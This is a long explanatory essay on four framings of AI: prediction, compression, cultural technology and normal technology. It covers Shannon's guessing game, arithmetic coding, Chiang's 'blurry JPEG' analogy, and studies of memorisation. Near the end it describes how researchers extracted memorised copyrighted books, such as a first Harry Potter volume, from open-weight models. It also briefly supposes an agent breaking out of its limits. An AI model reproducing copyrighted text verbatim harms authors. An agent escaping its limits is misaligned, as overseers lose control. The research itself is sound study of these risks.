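# AI as prediction, compression, cultural technology and normal technology

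## What the four descriptions claim

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do work that otherwise takes human thought, such as translating a letter or writing a program. Since OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, most public argument about AI has been about language models and the products that companies build on them. Almost a billion people now use general-purpose AI, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by over 100 independent experts.

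Four descriptions of AI are that it predicts, that it compresses what people have written, that it is a cultural and social technology like print or markets, and that it is a "normal technology" like electricity. They compete with the familiar picture of AI as a new kind of mind, with its own aims and perhaps, one day, abilities far beyond those of humans. People have drawn conclusions about jobs, danger and law from each of the four descriptions, but the conclusions do not always follow.

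### How developers build a language model

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next token, which is a word or part of a word, given the text before it. After "The kettle is on the", a good model gives "stove" a high probability, "table" a lower one and "although" almost none. To generate text, the program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and computes new probabilities for the next token. It repeats this until the reply is complete, which takes several hundred draws for a 300-word answer.

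The probabilities come from a neural network, a large set of simple calculating units whose connections have adjustable strengths, or weights. Programmers don't write grammar or facts about kettles into it. In pretraining, the first stage, developers run the network over a huge amount of text, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next. According to the safety report, this uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which is good at continuing text but unreliable at answering questions, because on the web a question may be followed by another question as easily as by an answer.

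Post-training turns the model into an assistant. Developers train it further on examples of good answers and apply reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. The reward may reflect people's ratings of the answers or, for mathematics and code, an automatic check of whether they are right. Developers have also trained models to write out intermediate steps before they answer, which has brought large gains on hard problems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from size alone. This shift matters to the whole dispute because reinforcement learning does not aim to match existing text, and can reward a correct proof even if no one has written it before.

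### What "agent" means

Developers can also connect a model to tools such as a web browser, a file system or a program that runs code. The model writes a request, the surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the text that the model reads, and the model writes its next request. An agent is a model that runs in such a loop, so that it can take many steps towards a goal. The programmer Simon Willison, who once gathered 211 definitions on Twitter, similarly writes in *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025) that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives a stricter description of agents as systems that autonomously plan and act, and lists perception, planning, memory and execution as their four capabilities.

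Whether an agent has goals of its own is a separate question. Willison considered adding "set by a user" to his definition but left it out because one model can already set the goal for another. But he denies that AI agents form goals and intentions as people do. Much of the disagreement about whether AI systems "are agents" arises because people don't say whether they mean a system that pursues a goal or one that has goals of its own.

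### Who put the descriptions forward

Engineers use "prediction" to mean the pretraining task, in which a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The economists' sense comes from Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb of the University of Toronto, who wrote in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that prediction happens when "you use information you do have to produce information you do not have". Their examples are forecasting tomorrow's weather from past weather and labelling a picture using pictures that already have labels. On this view, AI sharply lowers the price of prediction, while people still have to judge how good or bad each outcome of each action would be.

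Both senses of prediction apply to Google's Smart Reply, which Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) discuss in *Artificial Intelligence*. Smart Reply scanned incoming email and offered three likely responses. Within weeks of becoming a default in 2018, it produced 10% of all Gmail replies. The software predicted text, which is prediction in the engineer's sense, and the user then decided whether to send it, which is the step the economists emphasize. Most uses of a language model fit the economists' scheme less well. A chatbot makes thousands of token predictions to write a poem, but the poem doesn't forecast anything or inform a particular decision.

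The compression description is older than language models and rests on Claude Shannon's 1948 theorem about how short a code can be, which ties good prediction to short codes. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) uses the theorem to argue that current training methods already optimize for maximum compression. This compression is lossless, meaning that anyone with the model can restore the original file exactly. The writer Ted Chiang drew a comparison with lossy compression in 2023, when he likened a language model to a blurry JPEG of the web. A JPEG restores a picture only approximately. Both comparisons can hold, because a model can shorten new text without loss while its weights keep only an approximate record of the text it learned from.

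Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and the psychologist Alison Gopnik described large models as cultural technologies, which, like writing, print and the library catalogue, change how people pass on what they know. Gopnik then wrote *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) with a political scientist, a statistician and a sociologist. The article, published in *Science* in March 2025, added markets, bureaucracies and elections to the comparison. These are social technologies, which process information so that many people can coordinate. A price, for example, lets people buy a product without learning how the factory works. On this account, someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier job applicants. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) develops the social half of the idea. Its central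 term is coarse-graining, a simplified representation that keeps some features of a complex thing and discards the rest.

In April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They use "normal technology" as a description of present AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, and that its large effects will arrive over decades through diffusion, the slow spread of a technology together with the changes in skills, organisations and laws that its use requires. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so a normal technology can still be important.

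### The picture they oppose

Narayanan and Kapoor say the rival picture treats AI as "akin to a separate species", highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent. They cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom among its sources. Farrell and Shalizi trace it further back, to the novelist Vernor Vinge, who in 1993 wrote of a coming "Singularity" in which machines would pass quickly from human-level to superhuman intelligence. The Toronto economists Gans, Goldfarb and Agrawal took their examples from film, writing in *Prediction Machines* that prediction does not get us HAL or Skynet.

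The picture has a more careful form than its opponents' summaries suggest. Its defenders can grant that today's chatbot is a tool, because their claim is about what comes later. For some of them, such as Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, that claim depends heavily on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Defenders have continued to reply to the normal-technology essay. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, attributes the essay's popularity mainly to people, including the post's own author, wanting it to be true.

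The four descriptions conflict with this to different degrees. The compression result is compatible with all of it, since a superintelligent agent could be an excellent compressor. Farrell and colleagues deny that large models are agents or that greater scale will make them agents, but they see no reason in principle why some other artificial system could not become one. Narayanan and Kapoor go furthest and call the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent.

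The *Science* article's argument also depends heavily on the word "agent", which it reserves for beings that act on a changing world, build and revise models of it, and design novel goals. A coding agent that runs a test, reads the error message and rewrites its program does some of this, but perhaps not all. That makes the article's flat denial of agency harder to apply to coding agents than to a chatbot that only answers questions.

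### Four questions

The descriptions have coexisted largely because they answer different questions: what developers trained the system to do, what it retains, what it passes between people, and how society takes it up. They could all be true of a single system, such as a hypothetical model that drafts letters in a benefits office. Its developers trained it to predict text. Its weights retain an approximate record of many thousands of official letters, and through it the present clerks pick up the habits of earlier ones. The office needed three years to change its procedures before anyone could use the model.

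| Description | Question it answers | Comparison | Inference that people usually draw | Finding that would count against the inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | What did developers train the system to do? | Autocomplete; a weather forecast | The model handles word statistics and nothing more; people keep the judgement | Models that represent and use the state of the thing described; machines that weigh outcomes well without people |
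| Compression | What does the system retain? | A zip file; a blurry JPEG | Output is at best a degraded copy of the training text | Verified results that the training text did not contain |
| Cultural and social technology | What does the system pass between people? | Print, the library catalogue, markets, bureaucracies | The system is no agent, and its effects depend on people and institutions | Systems that seek new evidence, revise their beliefs and pursue goals that nobody gave them |
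| Normal technology | How does society take the system up? | Electricity, the internet | Large effects take decades, and people can keep control by familiar means | Rapid change across the economy soon after a jump in capability; agents that defeat well-run controls |

The last two rows are partly in tension. Farrell and colleagues write that cultural and social technologies have markedly different effects from steam or electricity, while Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity. But the first claim is about the kind of effects AI has, and the comparison with electricity is about how fast they arrive. Farrell treats the two views as complementary. In *Understanding AI as a social technology*, he notes that the normal-technology approach allows for sweeping consequences but has few specific arguments about what they might be, and he offers the social view as a way to supply some.

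The weak point is usually the step from the third column of the table to the fourth. A training objective determines which outputs score well, but not what the network has to compute to produce them. The compression description supports opposite inferences. Delétang and colleagues hold that a model that compresses well also generalises well, meaning that it handles cases it has not seen, while the JPEG comparison suggests loss and blur. The economists' papers also describe a way their own inference could fail. Agrawal and colleagues describe machines that learn to predict what a person would do by watching human operators. Judgement then becomes another thing to predict, and the machine can make the whole decision.

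Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis is harder to pin down. In a later essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they say its core is that a long causal chain connects gains in capability to effects on society, with many points at which people can intervene. They call this a very weak claim that many readers find almost tautological. They add that a technical breakthrough tomorrow should not make anyone more sceptical of the thesis, because they expect slow effects even if capabilities advance quickly. Most benchmark results are therefore not evidence for or against it. Two of their predictions do concern capability. They say AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading others to act against their own interest. They also point out that their economic argument (organisations adapt slowly) and their safety argument (control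 is achievable without scientific breakthroughs) barely overlap, so a reader can accept one and reject the other.

### What the evidence can show

A mathematical proof links prediction and compression for every model, so it cannot show what a particular trained network contains. To find that out, researchers have to experiment on the network's inner workings or its behaviour. Experiments can isolate causes, which little other evidence in this dispute can do, but their results may not hold in other settings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in real-world use. One reason is that test questions sometimes leak into the training data.

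Economic history shows how long factories took to reorganise around electric power. But there are only a few such cases, and they are a guide to AI only as far as AI resembles them, which is part of the dispute. Data on AI use are more direct evidence of diffusion, but different sources count different things, and a firm that has bought a subscription has not necessarily changed how it works. Narayanan and Kapoor remark that they disagree with *AI 2027* even about how fast AI is diffusing now, a question one might expect the data to settle.

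Incident reports can show that something is possible, but not how often it happens. A single well-documented case of an agent breaking out of its limits, for example, refutes the claim that this cannot happen. The developer whose system misbehaved often holds most of the records. Forecasts can be tested only after the period they cover, and one early result is mixed. Narayanan and Kapoor credit Daniel Kokotajlo, another *AI 2027* author, with eerily accurate predictions in 2021 about the technology of the following years, but say that his predictions about its social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction. Opinion studies can show whether people who think of AI as a tool want different laws from people who think of it as a mind, but not which group is right.

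## Why predicting text and compressing it are the same problem

The link between prediction and compression comes from telegraph and telephone engineering, where a shorter signal saves time on the line. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) treated a message as one selection from a set of possible messages and set its meaning aside as "irrelevant to the engineering problem". The length of a good code depends only on how probable each message is. Telegraph operators already used this fact when they sent the common letter E as a single dot and rare letters such as Q as longer signals.

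Shannon also tested how closely statistics alone could approximate English. Using what was in effect a very small language model, he produced strings in which each letter depended on the two letters before it, and then strings in which each word depended on the previous word. The word version included the sequence "attack on an English writer that the character of this".

### The guessing game

Three years later, in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon used a person as the predictor. The person guessed an unfamiliar passage one character at a time, counting the space as a 27th letter, and learned the right answer after each mistake. In one run, the person guessed 89 of 129 characters correctly. Shannon then rewrote the passage with a dash for every correct guess and the actual character for every wrong one. Only ROO, NOT, V and I remained of "THE ROOM WAS NOT VERY LIGHT".

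The shortened version loses no information if the receiver has what Shannon called an identical twin of the guesser, who makes the same guess in the same situation. A dash means the twin's guess is right, and everywhere else the shortened version supplies the letter. No human has a twin like this, but two copies of the same computer program, such as a language model, can play the two roles.

Shannon measured predictability in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If all 27 characters were equally likely, each would need about 4.75 bits. Taking into account how common each one is lowers this to about 4. A guesser who could see the preceding 100 letters got 80 of 100 characters right on the first guess. Shannon used the number of guesses each letter took to estimate that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter.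 He warned of considerable sampling error because he had only 100 samples for each length of context.

Counting guesses also can't measure confidence, because someone who is 90% sure of an E and someone who is 40% sure both guess E first. *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English* (Cover and King, 1978) showed that Shannon's bounds don't converge to the true entropy, except in degenerate cases. Cover and King asked people to bet on the next letter at odds of 27 for 1, so that the growth of a player's capital reflected how confident they were in each letter as well as how they ranked the letters. A language model's probabilities give the same information directly.

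### What each outcome costs

If a model gives an outcome probability *q*, the ideal code for that outcome is −log₂ *q* bits long. An outcome with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit, one with probability 1/4 takes 2 bits, and one with probability 1/1024 takes 10. Code lengths depend on probability because each code word rules out others. If "0" is a code word, no other code word can begin with 0, or the receiver could not tell where one word ends. A one-bit code word therefore uses up half of all the possible codes, and a two-bit word uses up a quarter. The average message is shortest when each outcome's share of the possible codes matches its probability.

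Suppose that "The kettle is on the" has four possible continuations, with the probabilities that Shannon used for his own worked example:

| Continuation | True probability | Best code | Bits | Bits if a model treats all four as equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stove | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| table | 1/4 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| shelf | 1/8 | 110 | 3 | 2 |
| floor | 1/8 | 111 | 3 | 2 |
| Average | | | 1.75 | 2 |

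The average in the fourth column is 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3 = 1.75 bits. Shannon called this the entropy of the source and proved that no code can average fewer bits. The model that treats the four words as equally likely averages 2 bits, a quarter of a bit more than necessary. A model that has the order backwards, with 1/8 for "stove", 1/8 for "table", 1/4 for "shelf" and 1/2 for "floor", averages 2.625 bits, more than the model that treats the words as equally likely.

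In general, if *p* stands for the true probabilities and *q* for the model's, then

expected cost = Σ *p* log₂(1/*q*) = Σ *p* log₂(1/*p*) + Σ *p* log₂(*p*/*q*).

The first term on the right is the entropy of the source, which no model can reduce. The second is the divergence between the source and the model, which is never negative and is zero only when the model's probabilities match the source's exactly.

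The expected length of the compressed text is also the log loss that developers minimise in pretraining, using real text as a sample from the unknown source. Each time training raises the probability of the token that actually came next from 1/8 to 1/4, the compressed text gets one bit shorter. Developers can measure the total loss, but nobody knows the entropy of all the text on the web, so they can't tell how much of the loss is unavoidable and how much a better model could remove.

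### Turning a model into a compressor

The table uses convenient probabilities. A token with probability 0.9 should take only 0.15 bits, but no code word can be shorter than one bit. Arithmetic coding, which Richard Pasco and Jorma Rissanen developed in the 1970s, solves this by encoding the whole message as a single number between 0 and 1. Suppose one kettle sentence ends in "stove" and the next, with the same four probabilities, ends in "table".

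1. The encoder divides the interval from 0 to 1 in proportion to the probabilities. "Stove" gets [0, 0.5), which means every number from 0 up to but not including 0.5. "Table" gets [0.5, 0.75), "shelf" [0.75, 0.875) and "floor" [0.875, 1).
2. The first word is "stove", so the encoder keeps [0, 0.5) and divides it in the same proportions.
3. The next word is "table", whose share of the smaller interval runs from halfway to three-quarters of the way along. The encoder keeps [0.25, 0.375).

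The final interval has a width of 1/8, the probability that the model gave to the pair of words (1/2 × 1/4). Identifying the interval takes −log₂(1/8) = 3 bits. In binary, the numbers in it are exactly those that begin 0.010, so the encoder sends 010.

The receiver runs the same model and reverses the steps. Binary 0.010 is 0.25, which lies in the share for "stove" and, within that share, in the part for "table". With a real language model the proportions change after every token, but the receiver can recompute them because it has already decoded the preceding text. The rounding adds at most about two bits to the whole message, however long it is, so how well the text compresses depends almost entirely on how well the model predicts it.

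### Turning a compressor into a model

Any compression program can also be turned into a predictor by compressing the text so far, then compressing it again with each possible continuation added. If "stove" makes the file 3 bits longer, its probability is 2⁻³, or 1/8, and if "although" makes it 12 bits longer, its probability is 2⁻¹², or 1/4096. Once rescaled to add up to 1, these probabilities predict the next word, and drawing words from them generates text.

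Delétang and colleagues used gzip, a common file-compression program, and Chinchilla, a language model with up to 70 billion weights, to generate the right half of each row of pixels in photographs from the left half. Neither produced a coherent picture, but gzip's output was much noisier. One reason is that gzip saves space by pointing back to strings that have already occurred. The saving may appear only after several characters, so testing only one character ahead can miss it.

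In general, language models make competitive compressors, but ordinary compressors make poor language models. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) starts from this gap and proves an equivalence between good language models and good compressors of a restricted kind, which it calls monotone. So "language modeling is compression" is safer as a statement about probabilities and code lengths than as a claim that any good compression program would also make a good language model.

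### Counting the size of the model

A receiver can't decode the compressed text without the model, so the model's size has to be included in the compressed size. Otherwise, a program that already contained all of Wikipedia would count as compressing it to one bit that means "print it".

The principle of minimum description length, which Rissanen proposed in 1978, is to choose the model that minimises the bits needed to describe the model plus the bits needed to encode the data with it. In the kettle example, the accurate model saves 0.25 bits per sentence over the model that treats all words as equally likely. If its probabilities take 100 extra bits to write down, the two totals are equal at 400 sentences, and with less data the cruder model has the smaller total. Memorising a detail therefore reduces the total only if the detail recurs often enough to save more bits than it takes to describe.

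Counting the model's own size as part of the compressed output makes a large difference for language models. At two bytes per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes, far more than it could save by compressing a one-gigabyte file. Delétang and colleagues found that for each size of dataset, there is a model size beyond which a larger model increases the combined size of the model and the compressed data. They also found that the largest models would need terabytes of data to save more space than they take up.

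Another way to measure the compressed size leaves out the weights, so the total for large networks is much smaller. The sender and receiver start with identical untrained networks and the same training program. They both train on each piece of text as soon as the receiver has decoded it, so their networks stay identical and the sender never has to send the weights. The total is the length of the training program plus the log loss accumulated along the way. This takes an enormous amount of computing, but it means that using a network with billions of weights doesn't necessarily make the description of the data long.

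### From compression to intelligence

The argument so far doesn't imply that a good compressor is intelligent, which is a separate claim with its own history. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor that averages the predictions of every possible program in a chosen programming language. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight in the average, so a program that is ten bits longer gets 1/1024 of the weight. To encode a text, the ideal predictor needs at most as many bits as any rival program needs, plus the length of the rival itself. If the rival is 8,000 bits long, that adds at most 0.008 bits per token over a million tokens. However, no computer can carry out the ideal predictor's calculation.

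The matching ideal for compression is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the data. The digits of π look random and go on forever, but a short program can generate them. Shannon had noticed in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* that these digits need not be transmitted if a machine at the receiving end can calculate them.

Marcus Hutter, a co-author of *Language Modeling Is Compression*, launched a contest based on this idea in 2006. The Hutter Prize rewards people for compressing a file of Wikipedia text as far as they can. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025), a project that the prize inspired, takes as its premise that intelligence and the ability to compress information are equivalent. The premise is somewhat intuitive, because grammar helps to predict one word of an encyclopedia, geography the next and arithmetic the one after that, so a predictor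 that keeps improving will eventually need more than simple tricks. In *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation*, Mahoney equated predicting text as well as a human with solving the problem of AI.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the best-known recent version of the argument in a 2023 talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley. *On Ilya Sutskever's "A Theory of Unsupervised Learning"*, a post on LessWrong, reproduces a transcript. Sutskever began by asking why training on one task, predicting raw text, should help with a different task that people care about.

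Sutskever's answer starts with two files. X is a huge collection of film reviews, and Y is a small set of reviews that people have marked as positive or negative. A good compressor that receives both files together will use patterns in X to shorten Y, so the result will be smaller than the total for the two files compressed separately. The saving measures what X and Y have in common. A perfect compressor would extract everything in X that is useful for Y, and Kolmogorov's shortest program is that compressor. Sutskever then treats a neural network as a small computer and training as a search through the programs it can run, so larger networks come closer to the ideal.

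He offered this last step as an analogy that holds "if you squint hard enough". He conceded that the behaviour of OpenAI's GPT models has a simpler explanation, since a model that has learned which text tends to follow which will continue a pattern. As a separate check, he pointed to work from 2020 in which OpenAI trained a network to predict the next pixel of an image. As the network's predictions improved, a simple classifier using its internal activity sorted images more accurately. On ImageNet, a large standard collection of photographs, the method did almost as well as the best comparable methods of the time.

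### How much of the stronger claim holds up

The weakest step in the argument is the one from the ideal compressor to an actual network. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that low log loss does not show that a model favours explanations that can be written as shorter programs. A compressor can exploit repeated strings and uneven frequencies without finding the rule behind the data. For example, gzip can shrink a file of the digits of π because only ten different characters occur, but it won't find the formula that generates them. A trained network may well find such rules in some cases, but its average log loss can't establish that it did.

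A looser connection between compression and intelligence has better support. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared 31 public models on 12 benchmarks and found a correlation of about −0.95 between bits per character and average score, so models that compressed better also scored higher. This is impressive, particularly because the models came from different organisations and had different designs. But it is still a correlation among well-trained models of one period, and it uses benchmark scores as a proxy for intelligence.

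A model can also get better at predicting text while getting worse at tests of language understanding and knowledge. *Information Abundance Paradox* (Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi, 2026) trained small language models on long books, changing only how much preceding text the models could see. The models did best on tests of language understanding, and of knowledge without reference material, with a window of about 2,048 tokens, but their prediction of ordinary text kept improving up to about 8,192. Uzunoglu and colleagues favour the explanation that a model can lower its loss either by storing a fact in its weights or by learning to look it up in the preceding text, and that long windows encourage looking up. They note that the shortness of the test questions may also explain part of the gap.

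Whether a compressor understands anything is harder to settle, partly because a zip program compresses text and few people would say it understands any of it. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) replies that all compression depends on some sensitivity to structure, and that the important question is which structure. It contrasts the astronomer Tycho Brahe with a stenographer. Both compress what they record, but this gives them different powers of prediction. This argument seems right, and it shifts the question from the total number of bits to what a given model has picked up.

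An average over tokens also gives every token equal weight, regardless of its importance. In a long answer about a medicine, the difference between "5" and "50" milligrams may be one token among hundreds, so getting it wrong barely changes the score. Small errors can also accumulate when a model generates text from its own earlier output. Delétang and colleagues therefore say that theory gives no strong guarantee that good compression leads to good samples, although in practice the two often go together. Sutskever has become more cautious about what today's models have achieved, saying in a later interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ilya Sutskever*, that they "generalize dramatically worse than people".

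Prediction is also only part of intelligence by Hutter's own definition, which Huang and colleagues quote: "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". A perfect forecast of an opponent's next chess move would help a player who wants to lose as much as one who wants to win. *Agentic System as Compressor* (2026) tries to extend the compression view from single models to whole agents, but code length alone does not determine what an agent's goal is.

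This gap matters in practice because reinforcement learning replaces the objective that the theorem describes. Suppose a developer rewards the kettle model for answering "stove" until it gives that word a probability of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01. Users may like the model better, but its average code length on the original text rises from 1.75 bits to about 3.34. Huang and colleagues concentrated on base models for a similar reason, since fine-tuned models are no longer general-purpose compressors. The new code length also doesn't show which answer the developer rewarded. If one model were trained this way to answer "shelf" and another to answer "floor", both would average about 5.82 bits, even though they would almost never give the same answer.

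## Experiments on compression and memorisation

*ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (Chiang, 2023) begins its comparison between language models and lossy compression with a faulty photocopier. In 2013, workers at a German construction company copied the floor plan of a house whose three rooms had areas of 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres. In the copy, all three labels read 14.13. The Xerox machine saved space by storing a single image for regions that its software classed as similar, and these included the three labels. The wrong numbers were sharp and readable, so the workers had less reason to suspect an error than if the copy had been blurry.

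Chiang then asks readers to imagine saving all the text on the web to a private server with only 1% of the space it needs. An algorithm that stored statistical regularities could make the text fit, but nobody could search the result for an exact quotation because the original wording would be lost. He thinks ChatGPT resembles such an archive, and that the facts it invents are compression artefacts like the room labels. If 99% of the original is gone, he argues, much of what the program reconstructs will be fabricated, and its fluent prose makes this hard to notice.

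His main evidence against real understanding comes from arithmetic. The best way to compress a file of a million sums is probably to work out the rules of arithmetic and store a calculator program, which would also get sums that aren't in the file right. GPT-3, the model from which OpenAI built ChatGPT, almost always added or subtracted two-digit numbers correctly, but its accuracy fell to 10% with five-digit numbers, and its errors suggested that it didn't carry the 1. This was a reasonable test in early 2023, but later models add five-digit numbers reliably, so the example describes GPT-3 and not language models in general.

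Chiang also said that the analogy would fail if a model's output were good enough to train new models on, which he suspected would take a major breakthrough. In December 2024, Microsoft released Phi 4, which it had trained largely on text from other models. This counts against the analogy, though somewhat less than it seems to, because developers select and check such text, and the checking can add information that the model that wrote it lacked.

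### What the compression removes

A week after Chiang's essay, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow proposed a different comparison in *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Juice makers take the water out of orange juice, and the customer later adds different water. Fortnow treats everything people have written as a random example of what they could have written. In his comparison, training removes the randomness, like the water, and generating text adds new randomness. A JPEG program should return something close to the original picture, but a chatbot can explain photosynthesis without returning anything close to the original Wikipedia article.

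In the mathematics behind this idea, the shortest description of an article has two parts. The first is a program that describes a set of possible articles, and the second identifies the actual article within that set, which takes log₂ *m* bits if the set has *m* members. If the shortest description has 100,000 bits and the program takes 30,000, the other 70,000 only specify which of the possible versions somebody happened to write. An ideal model would keep the 30,000 bits and draw a new version at random. Fortnow adds that no algorithm can find the ideal program in general, so real models will sometimes make mistakes.

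Fortnow's picture fits paraphrase better than Chiang's JPEG does, and it can explain invented facts about as well. An arbitrary fact, such as a minor poet's birthday, is effectively random to a compressor because almost nothing else in an encyclopedia helps to predict it. A model that discards the birthday along with the exact wording will later supply a new one that is plausible but probably wrong.

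### Text models on images and speech

Delétang and colleagues tested whether a language model can also compress kinds of data it was not trained on. They took a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale patches of photographs and recorded speech, and cut everything into pieces of 2,048 bytes. They then compressed the pieces by arithmetic coding, using predictions from Chinchilla, a model trained on web text, code and books. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original, so lower is better. The first three rows are for ordinary compression programs, which worked on the uncut files.

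| Compressor | Wikipedia | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip (general) | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 |
| PNG (images) | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 |
| FLAC (audio) | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 |
| Small model trained only on Wikipedia | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion weights | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |
| Chinchilla, with its own size counted | 14,008.3 | 14,048.0 | 14,021.0 |

Chinchilla beat PNG on images and FLAC on speech. The paper's abstract gives better figures for Chinchilla, 43.4% on images and 16.4% on speech, which don't match the table of results. The small model, with 3.2 million weights, more than doubled the size of the images and the speech, so being good at predicting Wikipedia is not enough to compress other kinds of data. Chinchilla's weights stay fixed during the test, but the first pixels of an image patch help it predict the later ones. The last row of the table adds the size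 of the model itself, which eliminates the saving.

The result suggests that Chinchilla learned more than which English words tend to follow which, but it is harder to say how much more. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, and a program can save a lot of space by using this pattern alone. PNG also dates from 1996, so it is not the strongest compressor to compare with Chinchilla.

### Bits per character and test scores

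Huang and colleagues found their strong correlation between compression and benchmark scores by matching each kind of test with similar text. They used web pages for tests of knowledge, Python code for programming and mathematics papers for mathematics, with around 100 million characters of each. All the text dated from 2023, so the models were unlikely to have trained on it, and every model had a context of 1,900 tokens. The correlation was about −0.95 within each area and −0.93 over all three together, where a straight line predicted the average scores with a typical error of about three percentage points.

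The correlation became much weaker when Huang and colleagues paired mathematics tests with web pages, or knowledge tests with code. The study found that models which predict code well tend to write code well, and similarly for mathematics and knowledge. This is useful, but the weaker correlations suggest that the study did not find a single ability to compress that stands in for intelligence, which would have been more surprising. The researchers also left Alibaba's three Qwen models out of the mathematics calculation. These models scored above the line and gave the test questions unusually high probabilities, which suggested that they had trained on some of those questions.

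The study used base models from 2023 and early 2024, so it provides little evidence about the gains developers have since made through post-training. Newer work also suggests that describing training as compression into the weights is too simple. Uzunoglu and colleagues took Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights and trained them further on exam questions in health, economics, law and psychology, placing eight documents before each question. In some runs all eight documents were about the subject of the question, and in others none were. The models trained with relevant documents did better in later tests when the documents supported the right answer, but worse with no documents or misleading ones. This fits the trade-off between storing facts and looking them up that Uzunoglu and colleagues proposed for pretraining.

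### How much a model can memorise

A model can reproduce something without having memorised it. If someone asks for 2¹⁰⁰, a model that can multiply may give all 31 digits without ever having trained on them. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, therefore measure memorisation by code length:

memorised bits = bits needed with a reference model − bits needed with the reference model and the trained model together.

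The reference model represents general knowledge of the language. If a passage takes 200 bits to encode with the reference model alone and 20 bits with both models, the trained model has memorised 180 bits about that passage.

To find the most that a model can memorise, Morris and colleagues trained small GPT-style models, with between 100,000 and 20 million weights, on random strings, which have no general patterns to learn. Each string had 64 tokens, each drawn with equal probability from 2,048 possibilities, so a token carried 11 bits and a string carried 704. As they added strings, the total that a model memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the precision of each weight from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so most of the extra bits were not used for memorisation.

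They then repeated the experiment with web text. The models memorised individual passages until they reached their capacity, then memorised less as they began to generalise. Their predictions of unseen text got worse as the dataset approached their capacity and improved quickly once the dataset exceeded it. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model without room to store each passage separately has to share information between passages, which produces generalisation.

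The estimate of 3.6 bits per weight puts a rough limit on how much a large model can memorise. Meta trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens. By this estimate, the model could hold 28.8 billion bits, or about one bit for every 520 tokens of training text.

The figure of 3.6 does not apply to every model. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a similar experiment with random labels, in which the fitted value was about 0.78 bits per weight. Both figures describe what training achieved, not the most a network could hold. At 0.78 bits per weight, the Llama model would have about one bit for every 2,400 training tokens. At either figure, it is very unlikely to contain a copy of more than a small fraction of its training text.

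### Which books can be recovered

A low average still leaves plenty of room to memorise individual works. At one bit per letter, which is within Shannon's range for English, a novel of 450,000 letters is about 56 kilobytes. At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 70 billion weights could hold over 30 gigabytes.

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models with publicly downloadable weights on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers had used for training. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They repeated this every ten characters through the book. They counted a continuation as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%.

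The 0.1% threshold is strict, because a model has to give each of the 50 tokens a probability of about 87% on average to reach it. At that threshold, the whole continuation takes about 10 bits to encode. Shannon's lowest estimate for English would imply about 120 bits for the same 200 or so letters.

The results varied widely between books and between models. With a stricter threshold of 1%, the extracted passages covered 91% of the first Harry Potter book in Llama 3.1 70B, 25% in the older Llama 1 65B and 0.4% in Pythia 12B. Llama 3.1 70B had also memorised almost all of George Orwell's *1984*. But *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the writers who sued Meta, stayed below 0.4% in every model. Only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3 passed the test, even in Llama 3.1 70B. Cooper and colleagues also got this model to generate a nearly perfect copy of the whole first Harry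 Potter book from the first few words of its first chapter.

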